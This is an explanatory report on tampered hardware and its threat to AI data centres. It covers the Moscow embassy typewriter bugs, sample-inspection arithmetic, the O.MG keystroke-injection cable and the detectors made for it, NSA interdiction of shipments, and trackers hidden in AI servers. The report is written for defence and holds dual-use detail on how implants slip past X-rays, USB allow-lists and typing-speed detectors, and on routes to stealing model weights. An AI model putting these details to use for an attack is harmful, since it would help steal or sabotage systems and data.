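# Tampered hardware that looks genuine, and how AI operators can detect it

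## What tampered hardware is and why checking a sample can miss it

Hardware tampering means altering a physical device so that it still does its ordinary job but also serves whoever altered it. Intelligence services have used it against embassies for decades. It now concerns companies that build and run AI, whose data centres hold thousands of near-identical servers. Many people handle those servers before they are switched on, and the servers later hold trained models that rivals and hostile governments would like to copy or sabotage.

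One of the best-documented cases involves typewriters. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) replaced much of the electrical office equipment in the American embassy in Moscow and shipped the old machines home for examination. Six of the 44 typewriters among them contained a bug. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), an NSA history of the affair, explains that sensors hidden in a metal bar picked up the movement of the small arms that positioned the type ball, and a transmitter in the same bar sent the characters out by radio in short bursts. Inspectors later found seven more bugged typewriters in the embassy and three in the Leningrad consulate. Staff had used such machines for about eight years. Soviet intelligence most likely installed the bugs while Soviet customs held the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each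 one.

### Tampered, counterfeit, vulnerable, or made that way

A tampered device, like those typewriters, is a unit that someone has altered after its maker approved the design, so that it does something the buyer does not know about. The bug was an implant, which is an added component that gives an attacker access or control. Interdiction is the interception of a shipment to alter the goods before they reach the buyer.

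Tampering can take less visible forms. An interposer is a circuit that sits between two parts and can read or change the signals passing between them. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's own circuitry, made during design or manufacture. An attacker can also leave every component in place and rewrite the firmware, the low-level software stored on a device to start and control its hardware.

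A counterfeit is a unit sold under a false identity, usually for profit, and it may have no hidden function. *5G Hardware Supply Chain Security Through Physical Measurements* (Booth, Dowell et al., 2022) distinguishes used chips pulled from old boards, copies made outside the original maker's supply chain, and parts relabelled as something else. According to *The Die is Cast* (Levine, 2020), the US Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked for quotes on military-grade chips whose part numbers did not exist. It received at least 40 offers, and some of the vendors delivered parts. A counterfeit can also be tampered hardware, since an attacker may swap a genuine device for a lookalike with an implant inside. But a tampered unit can also have a genuine label and serial number, so proof that a server came from its maker does not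 show whether anyone has altered it since.

Genuine products also have flaws. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* describes weaknesses in the baseboard management controller (BMC) of Nvidia's DGX servers. The BMC is a small computer on a server's board that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when its main processor is off. According to Eclypsium, which sells products for checking firmware, an attacker could have used the weaknesses remotely to plant a lasting backdoor with control over all the software on the server. These weaknesses alone do not make a DGX server a tampered device, but an individual server becomes one if somebody uses them to rewrite its firmware.

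A backdoor can also be part of the maker's design, in which case every unit has it. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) describes a type of contactless access card with a secret access mechanism in the hardware. Anyone who knew about the mechanism could bypass all of a card's protections within minutes by holding the card near a reader. A customer who compared a hundred of these cards would have found them all alike. Comparing units can expose tampering that affects only some of them, but not a flaw or backdoor that they all share.

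### Why a working machine proves little

An ordinary acceptance test checks that hardware behaves as expected, for example that a server starts, reports the right amount of memory and runs a benchmark at the right speed. A visual check tests whether the hardware looks as expected. Neither gives any assurance that nobody has added anything, and the Moscow typewriters would have passed both.

Chip makers face the same problem with more sophisticated tests. They feed a chip automatically generated input patterns and compare its output with that of a simulated design. Levine points out that this can catch a change to a known function but will miss added logic, because the tester knows nothing about the extra circuit and so cannot search specifically for the input that activates it. If the circuit responds only to one particular 64-bit value, a tester who tries a billion values a second would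 need about 585 years to try them all.

Inspectors can detect tampering by comparing a device with one they have reason to trust. NSA staff X-rayed the embassy equipment and compared the images with those of standard machines, but even then the result was not clear-cut. Maneki relates that a technician noticed an extra coil on a power switch and X-rayed the whole typewriter. The next morning the engineers argued over whether they had found a bug, since some models had memory that could explain the additional circuits. The agency had also found that the diagrams it obtained for embassy equipment often did not match what the suppliers had delivered.

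A laboratory might use a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional X-ray image from many two-dimensional ones. This helps with inspecting boards and connectors, but the features inside a chip are far smaller. A full teardown under an electron microscope can recover the chip's layout, but it partly or wholly destroys the chip. Other tests leave the chip intact and measure its power use or timing, but natural variation between genuine chips can hide a small trojan.

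Software is much easier to check than hardware. Immediately before running a program, a user can compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the program changes, and compare it with the hash of the version that experts reviewed. bunniestudios' *Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, an essay by one of the builders of an open-source laptop, argues that no "hardware hash function" exists. An inspector can check a design, a sample chip, or a machine on the factory floor, but somebody can alter the machine between the check and its use. Even the software check depends on hardware, because a malicious chip computing the hash could forge the result.

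Server security often uses cryptography to narrow this gap. An attestation is a signed statement from a device about its identity and the firmware or software it is running. A platform certificate is a maker's signed list of the components in a particular machine, which the buyer can compare with what arrives. Confidential computing processes data in a hardware-protected area that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change. These methods depend on a root of trust, a component that must work correctly for all later security checks to be reliable. An attacker who controls that component can make the later checks pass. Even if the root of trust is intact, an added circuit that only monitors signals may never appear in any signed statement.

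### From chip design to repair

A server's history offers many openings, and they differ in how many machines an attacker can reach through each.

The first stage at which a chip can be tampered with is design. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, software tools turn the description into a physical layout, and the design team adds blocks of circuitry licensed from other firms. An insider, a block supplier or somebody who has corrupted the design tools could insert a trojan, and the change would normally go into every chip made from the design. A trojan in every chip is easier to catch. In *TPAD*, a proposal for chips that check themselves, Wu, Ganesan and colleagues (2015) reason that cutting open a few finished chips should reveal a trojan that a design tool has put into all of them. They note an exception, in which the toolmaker cooperates with a chip factory to mix a limited number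 of altered chips in with the clean ones. A trojan inserted before the design is approved is also harder to detect, because every chip will match its approved design. Licensed blocks pose a similar difficulty, as there is often no trusted copy to compare them with.

During fabrication, a factory called a foundry prints the chip's layout onto silicon wafers. Staff there could edit the masks that carry the layout, or change the chemistry that sets a transistor's electrical properties. Levine stresses that this takes detailed knowledge of the chip as well as access to the production line. Wu and colleagues allow that the changes could affect a whole production run or only some of its chips.

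Assembly brings in more companies. One firm packages and tests the chips, another mounts them on circuit boards, and a third may put the boards into servers. A worker or manager at any of these firms could add or replace a component on a single board or a whole production run. A large semiconductor company can have more than 16,000 suppliers, so the buyer of a server is unlikely to know everyone involved.

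Before a server ships, an attacker may not know who will receive it, but afterwards the customer's address is on the box. bunniestudios lists couriers, customs officials and warehouse workers among those who could open it, and describes an even simpler route: buying a product, altering it and returning it to the seller in its original packaging. The attacker can tamper with as few units as they like, from one machine to one customer's consignment.

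Recent thefts show that outsiders can get physical control of data centre equipment in transit. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, which draws on an NBC investigation from October 2026, puts the value of computing and related equipment stolen in transit since June at more than $100 million. Interdiction is harder than theft because the equipment must also be returned to the shipment on time and looking untouched.

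During installation, contractors and technicians handle the servers and the cabling, power and cooling around them, and they might alter a rack or two. The conference talk *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware* points out that even a buyer who personally carried a machine home from the factory would still be exposed to an "evil maid", the security term for a visitor who tampers with a machine left unattended.

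Hardware can also be tampered with during repairs, for as long as the server is in use. A technician may swap a memory module, or a board may go to a workshop and come back. Repairs usually affect one machine at a time, long after the delivery inspection. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* notes that brief physical access can be enough to overwrite firmware without leaving obvious marks.

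### The parts of an AI server and what an attacker could want from them

An AI server does most of its computing on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of training and running models. A conventional processor runs the operating system and sends work to the accelerators. The model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, pass through the server's memory and the accelerators' memory. The baseboard management controller (BMC) supervises the whole machine. Network cards and cables connect the server to others, because a large model needs many servers working together. Even a cable has room for an implant. The O.MG cable looks like an ordinary charging cable but contains a small computer and a radio. Power supplies and the equipment behind them never handle the model's data directly, but an attacker who tampers with them can cut the server's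 power or measure how much it uses, which sometimes reveals secrets such as encryption keys.

Theft is the most obvious aim. A model's weights encode its core capabilities, according to RAND, so whoever copies them gets the model without paying to train it. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, values the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. An implant with access to memory or to the links between chips might read them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) cites an attack in which researchers with physical access to a GPU recovered entire neural networks from the unencrypted traffic between it and the rest of the computer. But the largest models' weights run to terabytes, according to IAPS, and sending that much data out of the building unnoticed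 with a tiny radio would be difficult. Encryption keys, passwords and customers' prompts are much smaller, so an attacker might settle for those, or use the keys to get the weights another way.

A subtler attack would change a model's behaviour. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports an analysis by Eclypsium, a security vendor, of how someone who controls firmware, memory controllers or management processors could bias a running model. For example, a model that writes software might start to choose unsafe components. The vendor's analysis describes what is possible, and an attacker would need a good understanding of which numbers to change to steer a model this precisely through its hardware.

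Sabotage requires less finesse. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that University of Toronto researchers cut a machine-learning model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% by flipping a single bit in GPU memory. Although they exploited a weakness in genuine hardware rather than an implant, the result suggests how much damage an attacker could do by controlling memory. A drop that large would be noticeable, but Smith and Ingram also mention attackers who slow a system down or flood it with false alarms, either of which an operator could easily mistake for an ordinary fault.

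### The arithmetic of inspecting a sample

Opening and X-raying every server is slow and expensive, so a buyer may prefer to inspect some of them. Suppose the buyer picks a random fraction f, that k units in the delivery are altered, and that inspection is perfect, meaning that it exposes every altered unit an inspector examines. Each altered unit escapes selection with probability 1 − f. All k escape with probability of about (1 − f)^k, so the chance of finding at least one is about

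1 − (1 − f)^k

A buyer who inspects 500 of 10,000 servers, or 5%, has a 5% chance of finding a single altered server. If ten are altered, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. To raise that chance to 95%, the buyer must inspect about 26% of the servers, or some 2,600. If only one server is altered, a 95% chance of finding it requires inspecting 9,500.

| Servers inspected, of 10,000 | 1 altered | 10 altered | 100 altered |
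|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 500 (5%) | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 2,600 (26%) | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The chance of catching tampered hardware hardly depends on the size of the delivery. If a company grows from 10,000 servers to 100,000 and still inspects 5%, it does ten times the work for the same 40% chance of catching at least one of ten altered machines. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which is about data audits but uses the same mathematics, also gives an exact formula for a fixed number m of inspections among n items, k of them bad: 1 − C(n−k, m)/C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The two formulas agree closely for the 10,000 servers but differ when bad items make up a large share of a small batch. With 50 bad items in 100 and a 1% sample,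 the exact figure is 50% and the approximation is 39.5%.

If inspecting a chip destroys it, checking enough chips becomes impractical. Wu and colleagues consider a batch of 10,000 chips and a tester who wants a 99% chance of finding a trojan. If five chips are altered, they calculate that the tester has to destroy 58% of the batch (the formula above gives 60%). If only one is altered, the tester has to destroy 99%, which leaves 100 chips to use.

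Inspectors can also miss altered units that are in the sample. If an inspector recognises an altered unit only half the time, f in the formula halves, and the 40% chance drops to 22%. In Moscow, a technician had examined typewriters in 1978, six years before the discovery. He assumed that any modification would be in the power circuitry, so he X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor, and missed implants that ran on batteries at the time. The draw must also be unpredictable, because a courier who knows which crates will go to the laboratory can leave those alone.

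All this favours an attacker who picks one buyer and alters few machines. Sampling works better against cheating that needs many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes inspecting samples of AI chips to enforce rules on large training runs. A modest sample can suffice there because a large run needs many chips and an inspector has to catch only one of them. But a thief who wants model weights may need to alter only one well-placed server. Other customers' inspections don't help either. If a maker ships 100,000 servers and somebody alters ten on their way to a single company, every other customer could dismantle its whole delivery and find nothing.

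Sampling may still deter an attacker. A state that badly wants to keep its methods secret might not accept a 40% risk of exposure, and finding one tampered device would cast suspicion on the entire delivery. The buyer can also improve the odds by first inspecting the hardware an attacker would most want to tamper with. The embassy needed about 250 replacement typewriters, and 13 of its machines were bugged. Inspecting a dozen at random, even perfectly, would have had roughly an even chance of finding a bug. The NSA could get only 50 replacements in time, so it swapped out the typewriters in the most sensitive offices, and about one in seven of those it brought home had a bug inside.

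## The O.MG charging cable and its hidden computer

The O.MG cable looks like an ordinary USB cable, and it charges a phone and carries data like one, but it has a computer and a Wi-Fi radio hidden in one of its plugs. It can record keystrokes and send them out by radio, as the bugs in the Moscow typewriters did. Those bugs were the work of a state intelligence service, whereas a private buyer can now get the cable for less than $200. *O.MG Cable*, the product page of its seller, Hak5, presents it as a tool for red teams, the testers an organisation hires to attack its own defences, and limits it to authorised work. A tester who buys the cable knows what is inside, but it becomes the equivalent of a tampered device when it reaches someone who thinks it is an ordinary one.

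### From $20,300 to $120

The idea became public at the end of 2013, when news organisations published a leaked NSA catalogue of spying equipment, usually called the ANT catalogue after the team that built the devices. *COTTONMOUTH-I*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014), reprints the entry for a USB implant of that name. The NSA had fitted a radio transceiver, a USB hub and supporting electronics inside a standard rectangular USB plug. An operator could use the radio to load attack software onto a computer and collect data from it, even if the computer had no network connection. One version came permanently attached to a USB keyboard. The entry lists the implant as available from January 2009 and prices 50 units at $1,015,000, or $20,300 each.

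Some press reports gave a much lower price. The Register (2013) put 50 COTTONMOUTH cables at $200,000, or $4,000 each. That figure matches a different catalogue entry, reprinted in Schneier's *COTTONMOUTH-II*. COTTONMOUTH-II sat in a stacked pair of USB connectors and needed a separate radio relay elsewhere in the computer's case, so the self-contained COTTONMOUTH-I is the fairer comparison for a cable.

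Mike Grover, a security researcher who works under the initials MG, saw the catalogue and wondered whether he could build something similar for far less. MG writes in *USB Data Blocker Teardown* that three other researchers had already built an imitation, called TURNIPSCHOOL, in 2015. He recorded at the time, in *O.MG Cable*, that his first working prototype took about $4,000 and 300 hours over a month. He had never used professional circuit-board software before, and he cut the boards on a second-hand desktop milling machine that cost $950.

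MG told the podcast Darknet Diaries in July 2025 that he sold handmade cables at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2019 and began selling online in January 2020. He said he had to throw away about half of the first factory batch because the exposed silicon had cracked when workers tipped the finished parts into bags. By December 2024 the basic model cost $119.99, about 1/170 of the price of COTTONMOUTH-I, without adjusting for inflation. The Elite model, which adds keystroke logging, cost $179.99 in August 2022, according to AppleInsider's *Upgraded version of O.MG hacking cable packs nefarious new capabilities*.

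The two prices aren't quite comparable, since one is an agency's internal charge for a small run of secret equipment and the other is a shop price. Still, the fall is large enough that cost no longer limits such an attack to governments. MG also suggested to Darknet Diaries that a spy agency might prefer the cheap version because investigators who find a custom-built implant can guess who made it, while an O.MG cable could belong to anyone.

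Rivals have since pushed the price lower. CNX Software's *HackCable is a wireless-enabled, USB-C keystroke injection cable* covered one crowdfunded competitor in January 2025. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Wi-Fi controlled hacking USB cable stealthily packs in a microcontroller, microSD storage* described another, Hacknect. Its makers offered it to backers from about $82 and promised to publish the firmware. By late 2025, Hak5 was selling MG's third-generation Elite cable with a woven black covering, so buyers can no longer assume that an implant comes in plain white plastic.

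### How a plug passes for a keyboard

When someone plugs in a USB device, the device sends the computer a description that includes its maker, model and type. The computer loads the software for that type of device and begins to exchange data with it. Van Vliet (2024) explains in *Novel USB Rubber Ducky Payloads and Detection Mechanisms* that the USB standard does not require the device to prove that this description is true. The computer therefore cannot distinguish a real keyboard from a chip that sends the same description. (The Rubber Ducky is an older attack tool that looks like a memory stick and acts as a keyboard.)

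An ordinary USB 2.0 cable doesn't identify itself to the computer, because it only carries signals between the devices at its two ends. The implant in an O.MG cable leaves those signals alone until its operator activates it, then registers with the computer as a keyboard. Computers generally accept a new keyboard straight away, since a user whose only keyboard has just broken would have trouble approving a replacement.

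From then on, the computer treats the implant's keystrokes as the user's. Lotto, Marchiori and Conti (2026), in *QUACK! Making the (Rubber) Ducky Talk*, point out that these keystrokes take the same route through the operating system as real typing, so an attacker needs no software flaw and may not set off conventional malware defences. If the user has permission to delete a database, so does an attacker typing through the implant, and the logs will show the user's account doing it. MG puts the cable's top speed at nearly a thousand keystrokes a second, so a long command could appear and run before anyone had read it.

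Lotto and colleagues stress that a keyboard implant does not bypass a login, so the attack stops if the screen is locked and offers nothing useful to type into. A simple implant also cannot see the screen, and van Vliet notes that a pop-up window or a software update at the wrong moment can send its keystrokes to the wrong place.

When the Elite model connects a keyboard to a computer, it can record keystrokes, including passwords that an attacker can use to get past the lock screen. The thesis opens with an invented case in which an employee connects her keyboard with a free cable from a convention. The cable records her password for weeks, and the attackers then use it to unlock her computer during her breaks. Her employer finds no malware and blames her.

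The radio lets the attacker control the implant after the cable is in place. Somebody nearby can connect to the implant over Wi-Fi, or the implant can join a wireless network and contact a server elsewhere. MG also told Darknet Diaries about a newer feature that lets the implant exchange data with the computer while the computer lists it as a keyboard. The attacker can then see the results of a command, even on a machine with no network connection of its own.

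### What flat X-rays and CT revealed

An O.MG cable is very hard to recognise from the outside. MG delayed one model by a couple of months because its plug was 0.3 millimetres longer than the original's. Inspectors therefore have to look inside the cable, and a set of scans from December 2024 shows how well that works.

Lumafield, which makes industrial CT scanners, published images of Apple's Thunderbolt 4 Pro cable. The plug contained so many legitimate electronic components that people asked whether someone could hide malicious hardware in an ordinary cable. In response, Jon Bruner, a product lead at the company, scanned an O.MG USB-C cable and, for comparison, an Amazon Basics USB-C cable. He posted the results on 4 December, and Tom's Hardware reported them in *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*.

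The Amazon cable was far simpler inside. Even a flat X-ray of the O.MG plug showed a microcontroller (a complete small computer on one chip) and an antenna. The antenna was the stronger sign of tampering, because some high-end cables contain chips, but Bruner said that no normal USB connector has an antenna like this one. An antenna is also fairly easy to recognise, because it can be just a copper track of a certain length and thickness on the circuit board, as iFixit's *Analyzing PCB Structures in CT Scans* explains.

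The CT scan also revealed a second set of fine wires, leading to a second die stacked with the microcontroller. A die is the bare piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. This one was practically invisible in the flat X-ray, which combines everything along each line of sight into one shade of grey. A thin piece of silicon stacked on another barely changes that shade. A CT scan lets an inspector look at each layer separately, but even then, according to Tom's Hardware, the second die was hard to spot and appeared only after some adjustment of the display settings.

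The article concludes that such a cable could easily pass a cursory X-ray. That seems too strong for this cable, because anyone who compared its flat X-ray image with a plain cable's would see the antenna. The hidden die would matter more in a plug that should contain a chip, because an attacker could leave the visible layout as expected and stack the extra circuit out of sight. Bruner's team had bought a known attack tool and was looking for the implant, so their scans do not show how often an inspector would find one in a box of ordinary cables.

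The second die did not prove anything malicious by itself. Chip makers often stack memory with a small processor to save space, so it may have been storage. The same uncertainty affects legitimate cables. SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security threats, warns that many modern cables contain chips and that some of those chips have replaceable firmware. A scan shows the shape and density of the parts but not the instructions stored in them, so images of a genuine Thunderbolt cable would look the same before and after somebody rewrote its firmware.

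An attacker can also do without the antenna. MG's first cable had no radio and typed whatever he had stored in it beforehand. To judge such a cable from a scan, an inspector would need an image of a trustworthy cable of the same model and revision, and would still have to ask the maker what each chip was for.

### A cable on an administrator's desk

No public report appears to tie an O.MG cable to a crime. MG told Darknet Diaries that he could not point to any news story of harmful use in the five or six years the cable had been on sale. He also said that he turns away buyers who seem to want it for spying on a spouse, and that he once refused $30,000 for one custom cable. However, he has an interest in the product's reputation, and the lack of reports is weak evidence that the cable has not been misused, because an attacker can remotely wipe the implant and disable the cable, which the victim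 will then probably throw away.

Criminals have used the same method with other hardware. Lotto and colleagues cite a group called FIN7, which mailed USB devices to employees of transport, insurance and defence organisations. When plugged in, the devices registered as keyboards and typed commands that installed malware, which the group used in later ransomware attacks.

The most detailed accounts of the cable come from authorised tests that MG has described without naming the clients. In one of them, testers posing as internet technicians got into a server room and replaced a charging cable with an O.MG cable, on which they had copied a scratch from the original. Within a day, staff found two other planted devices and swept the room, but they missed the cable. The server had software that would have detected any malware designed to survive a restart, and its operating system was wiped about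 once a week, but the testers could use the cable to get back in each time. They kept access for six months and left only because the contract ended.

An AI company would have the most to lose if one of its administrators used such a cable. Suppose someone who runs its training cluster accepts a free cable at a conference and uses it to connect a keyboard. The administrator's computer has a command window open to the cluster and a browser logged in to the cloud provider. It may also have access to the BMCs, which administrators use to control the servers remotely. By sending keystrokes through the cable, the attacker can do whatever those open sessions allow, such as reading access keys, creating an account for later use or changing a training job.

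A terabyte of model weights would take more than a week to leave through the cable, even at 12 megabits a second, the top speed of the original USB standard. An attacker would do better to use the cable to type a command that made the company's own servers send the weights out, though limits on outgoing traffic could still catch that.

Phishing-resistant logins, such as those that use a hardware security key, would stop part of the attack. The key must sign a fresh challenge that is valid only for the genuine site, so a recorded password is not enough to log in from elsewhere. If the key also requires a touch, the cable cannot supply it. But none of this protects a session the administrator has already opened, because the cable can send its keystrokes after the login. Requiring a new touch before each sensitive action would help, although an administrator used to such requests might approve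 one that the attacker triggered.

With two-person approval, a second employee at a different computer must agree before the system exports weights, adds an administrator or installs firmware. A tampered cable on one desk can then only submit the request. The control depends on the second person reading the request carefully. It also fails if the first administrator can switch the rule off, and it doesn't protect information that one person may read alone.

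Separate networks would limit the damage if the cable were plugged into an office computer that could not reach the cluster. They would help much less if the cable were plugged into the computer reserved for cluster administration, which is already on the inner network. The implant's radio could connect that computer to someone in the car park without using the company's network.

A computer's separation from the internet may also be weaker than its owners believe. In another test MG described, the target was a computer used to examine evidence at a forensic laboratory, which thought the machine was air-gapped. The testers built an implant into the cable of an external hard drive and submitted the drive as evidence. The drive stayed connected for six days, and the testers found that they could alter files in the evidence store. The computer blocked only connections that used domain names,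 so a connection to a numerical address got through.

### Purchasing, adapters, allow-lists and detectors

The simplest control is to buy cables from known makers through trusted shops, as Bruner advised, and to issue them to staff from a locked stock. This deals with conference gifts and cables that an attacker leaves lying around. But it relies on the supplier, and MG told Darknet Diaries that one of his manufacturers had lost a box of about a hundred O.MG cables. He thinks the factory may have shipped them to a customer who had ordered plain ones, though they would not have been much use to an attacker in that state. Purchasing rules also don't stop a visitor from swapping a cable on a desk, and they don't cover a cable that arrives already attached to a hard drive.

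Power-only adapters, also called data blockers, go between a USB port and a device and let through electricity but no data. They are useful for charging a phone from a port you don't trust. Most phones check the data lines for a basic signal before they draw full power, so the adapter has to supply one. MG took apart a range of adapters and found three designs. The simplest joins the two data lines, and the second adds resistors. The third uses a controller chip, which lets more devices charge at full speed but is another unexamined chip on the data lines.

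Many of the adapters had sealed cases, so their owners could not check what was inside. Lab401 sells the *O.MG Unblocker*, an adapter of this kind with an O.MG implant inside, for €210. One manufacturer, PortaPow, has responded by cutting an opening in its connector so that buyers can see that the data contacts are missing. An adapter at the charger's end also does not help if the implant is in the plug at the phone's end, because the implant is still connected to the phone. The administrator in the example could not use an adapter because a keyboard has to send data.

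A USB allow-list makes the operating system accept only approved devices or kinds of device. Mendoza recommends such settings in *O.MG Cables*, a guide from an IT management company. They would block a careless attacker whose implant registered as an unapproved model. But the list relies on the device's description of itself, and an implant can copy the description of an approved keyboard. An implant that only listens to a real keyboard never registers at all, so the list cannot block it. *SPECTER* (2026), a study of how malware could leak data from air-gapped computers through their USB power controls, adds that approving a device does not limit how software on the computer uses it afterwards. Once an attacker has full control of the computer, the computer's own checks may also be unreliable.

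Some defenders watch how a keyboard behaves after the computer has accepted it. Van Vliet wrote a program that recognised O.MG cables by the way they registered with the computer. It also disconnected any keyboard that typed too fast, and worked best when it reacted to an average gap of 8 milliseconds over three keystrokes, or to two keystrokes within 75 milliseconds. At full speed the cable leaves only about one millisecond between keystrokes, so it stood out immediately. At ten keystrokes a second, the cable would pass both speed tests and could still type a short command in a few seconds.

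Lotto and colleagues therefore looked at typing rhythm, meaning how long each key stays down and how long the typist waits before pressing the next. They trained small classifiers on recordings of people typing and on artificial imitations, ranging from random delays to the output of neural networks trained on human typing. The classifiers could tell the two apart, and more sophisticated imitations were not always harder to detect. Detection depended more on whether the training data covered different kinds of imitation. These were offline tests on recorded and generated timings, and nobody has yet repeated them with a physical implant. A detector that waits for more keystrokes also gives the attacker's command more time to run.

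A cable detector tests a cable before anyone uses it. Hak5 sells one that MG designed, the *Malicious Cable Detector by O.MG*, alongside the cables. A dormant O.MG cable produces no signals of its own on the data lines, but its electronics still need power, so the detector measures the current 200,000 times a second and looks for a suspicious pattern. Hak5 promises that it detects all "known" malicious cables, which leaves out any that its designer has not seen. MG concedes that no defence is perfect.

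A legitimate chip also draws current. In the forum thread *Hak5 O.MG Malicious Cable Detector found something*, a buyer reports that the light flickered for one USB cable but not for two others, and asks whether such a cable should contain anything except wires. Somebody has to open or scan the cable to find out what the flicker means, because the detector can't identify what is inside.

A more expensive detector, Berkeley Varitronics Systems' *WireBadger Malicious Cable Detector*, starts at $1,249 and attracted coverage in June 2026. It plugs into both ends of a cable, measures the current and searches for hidden Wi-Fi and Bluetooth transmitters. Bastille, a wireless-security vendor, says the most reliable way to find an O.MG cable is to detect its radio. A radio search will miss an implant that has no radio or keeps it switched off during the test, although the current measurement might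 still reveal it. Neither detector's product page lists how many implants the device misses or how many good cables it flags.

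## Equipment altered in transit, from Cisco routers to Nvidia servers

Someone has to get a doctored cable onto the right desk, but an attacker who alters a router or server in transit can leave delivery to the courier, because the buyer has already ordered the machine and will install it. The NSA built a programme on this idea, and one of its managers described it in writing.

### How the NSA altered shipments

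The description comes from *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets*, a 2010 article that the head of the NSA's Access and Target Development department wrote for an internal newsletter. SIGINT is signals intelligence, the collection of communications and other electronic signals. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the article in May 2014, in a book based on the files Edward Snowden had taken from the agency.

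The NSA and its partners intercepted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment on their way to surveillance targets and diverted them to a secret location. There, staff from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's hacking unit, opened the boxes and fitted the equipment with "beacon implants", which would later contact the NSA from inside the target's network. They then repacked the equipment and sent it on to the original address. One photograph shows people carefully opening a package, and another shows the "load station" that put a beacon into a device.

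The author called these operations among TAO's most productive, because they placed access points in networks that were hard to enter from outside. The target bought the altered equipment, connected it and kept it running.

In one case, the NSA altered devices that it knew were bound for the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment's internet backbone. Several months later, a beacon in the altered equipment contacted the agency. Analysts surveyed the network and discovered that the company's mobile phone network ran over the same backbone. They set up automatic collection of its call records, which showed who was calling whom and from where. That access led to call records from other mobile networks in the region and, through one switch, to the content of targets' calls.

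An attacker who altered a network switch in an AI data centre could hope for something similar, since the traffic of many servers passes through it. The beacon in the Syrian case was silent for months, so a buyer who watched new equipment closely for its first few weeks might have seen nothing unusual. The article leaves open whether the NSA kept the beacon silent on purpose or the Syrians took months to install the equipment.

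### Cisco's response and what the document proves

One of the photographs showed a box with the logo of Cisco, the American maker of network equipment. TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers* quotes Cisco spokesman Nigel Glennie as saying that any tampering had happened without the company's knowledge or permission. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in a letter on 15 May 2014. According to Silicon UK's *Cisco’s Chambers Writes To Obama Over NSA Spying*, he warned that the allegations, if true, would undermine confidence in the whole industry. Cisco had also told investors that customers in some developing economies were delaying purchases because of the NSA revelations.

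Cisco's *Customer Recommendations*, first issued on 16 May, concluded that the published material contained nothing about specific Cisco products or how the NSA carried out the interdiction, and revealed no new security flaws. This was a fair reading, but it left customers with nothing particular to look for. Cisco could only advise them to secure their networks in general and to compare the traffic leaving each part of the network with what they expected. Comparing traffic is suited to finding a beacon, which must eventually contact someone.

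The newsletter article is strong evidence that the NSA was altering shipments by 2010 and that at least one altered delivery worked. The Intercept (2014) quotes another NSA document that defines supply-chain operations as intercepting equipment on its way to a target in order to modify it.

The article doesn't show that Cisco helped, or that the equipment sent to Syria was Cisco's. It also doesn't say how many shipments the agency altered or how many beacons never made contact. Its author was describing a success to colleagues, which is a reason to be careful with "most productive". It is also unclear whether a beacon was an extra chip, which an X-ray might reveal, or rewritten firmware. The words "load station" in a caption suggest that staff loaded software into the device, but that is a guess.

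Israeli intelligence arranged for explosives to be put into the pagers that exploded in Lebanon on 17 September 2024 during manufacture, so nobody had to divert a shipment and reseal it in time for delivery. Front companies sold the pagers to Hezbollah under the name of a known brand. The blasts killed at least twelve people, including two children, and injured thousands. Controls on transport can only protect goods that were sound when they left the factory, so even a perfect record of the pagers' journey to the customer would have shown nothing wrong.

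### Trackers hidden in AI servers

US authorities have also hidden location trackers in shipments of AI servers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and smugglers send them there through other countries. Reuters reported on the trackers in August 2025, and Maritime Professional republished the story in full as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that investigators put trackers only in selected shipments they thought likely to end up in China.

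Five other people, all working in the AI server supply chain, said they knew of trackers in shipments from makers such as Dell and Super Micro. The servers contained Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one case from 2024, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and some inside the servers. Another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers, and said the larger ones were about the size of a smartphone.

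Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in a US criminal case that August quoted a message from one alleged conspirator telling another to check a batch of servers for a tracker and to "look for it carefully".

The method is much older than AI chips: in 1985, US customs officers intercepted a crate of export-controlled equipment from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and installed a tracking device under a search warrant. According to one of Reuters' sources, agents today sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. They may or may not tell the manufacturer. Dell said it was not aware of any government initiative to put trackers in its shipments. The Nation Thailand's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025) includes Nvidia's reply that it does not install secret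 tracking devices in its products. This is consistent with the rest of the story, since nobody had said that Nvidia installed the trackers.

A tracker inside a server, unlike one on its shipping box, makes the server a tampered device, although a tracker that only reports its position gives nobody access to the server's data. This matters to ordinary buyers because, if the accounts are right, people opened finished servers from a major maker, put trackers inside and sent them on. An attacker would need the same opportunity to add an implant.

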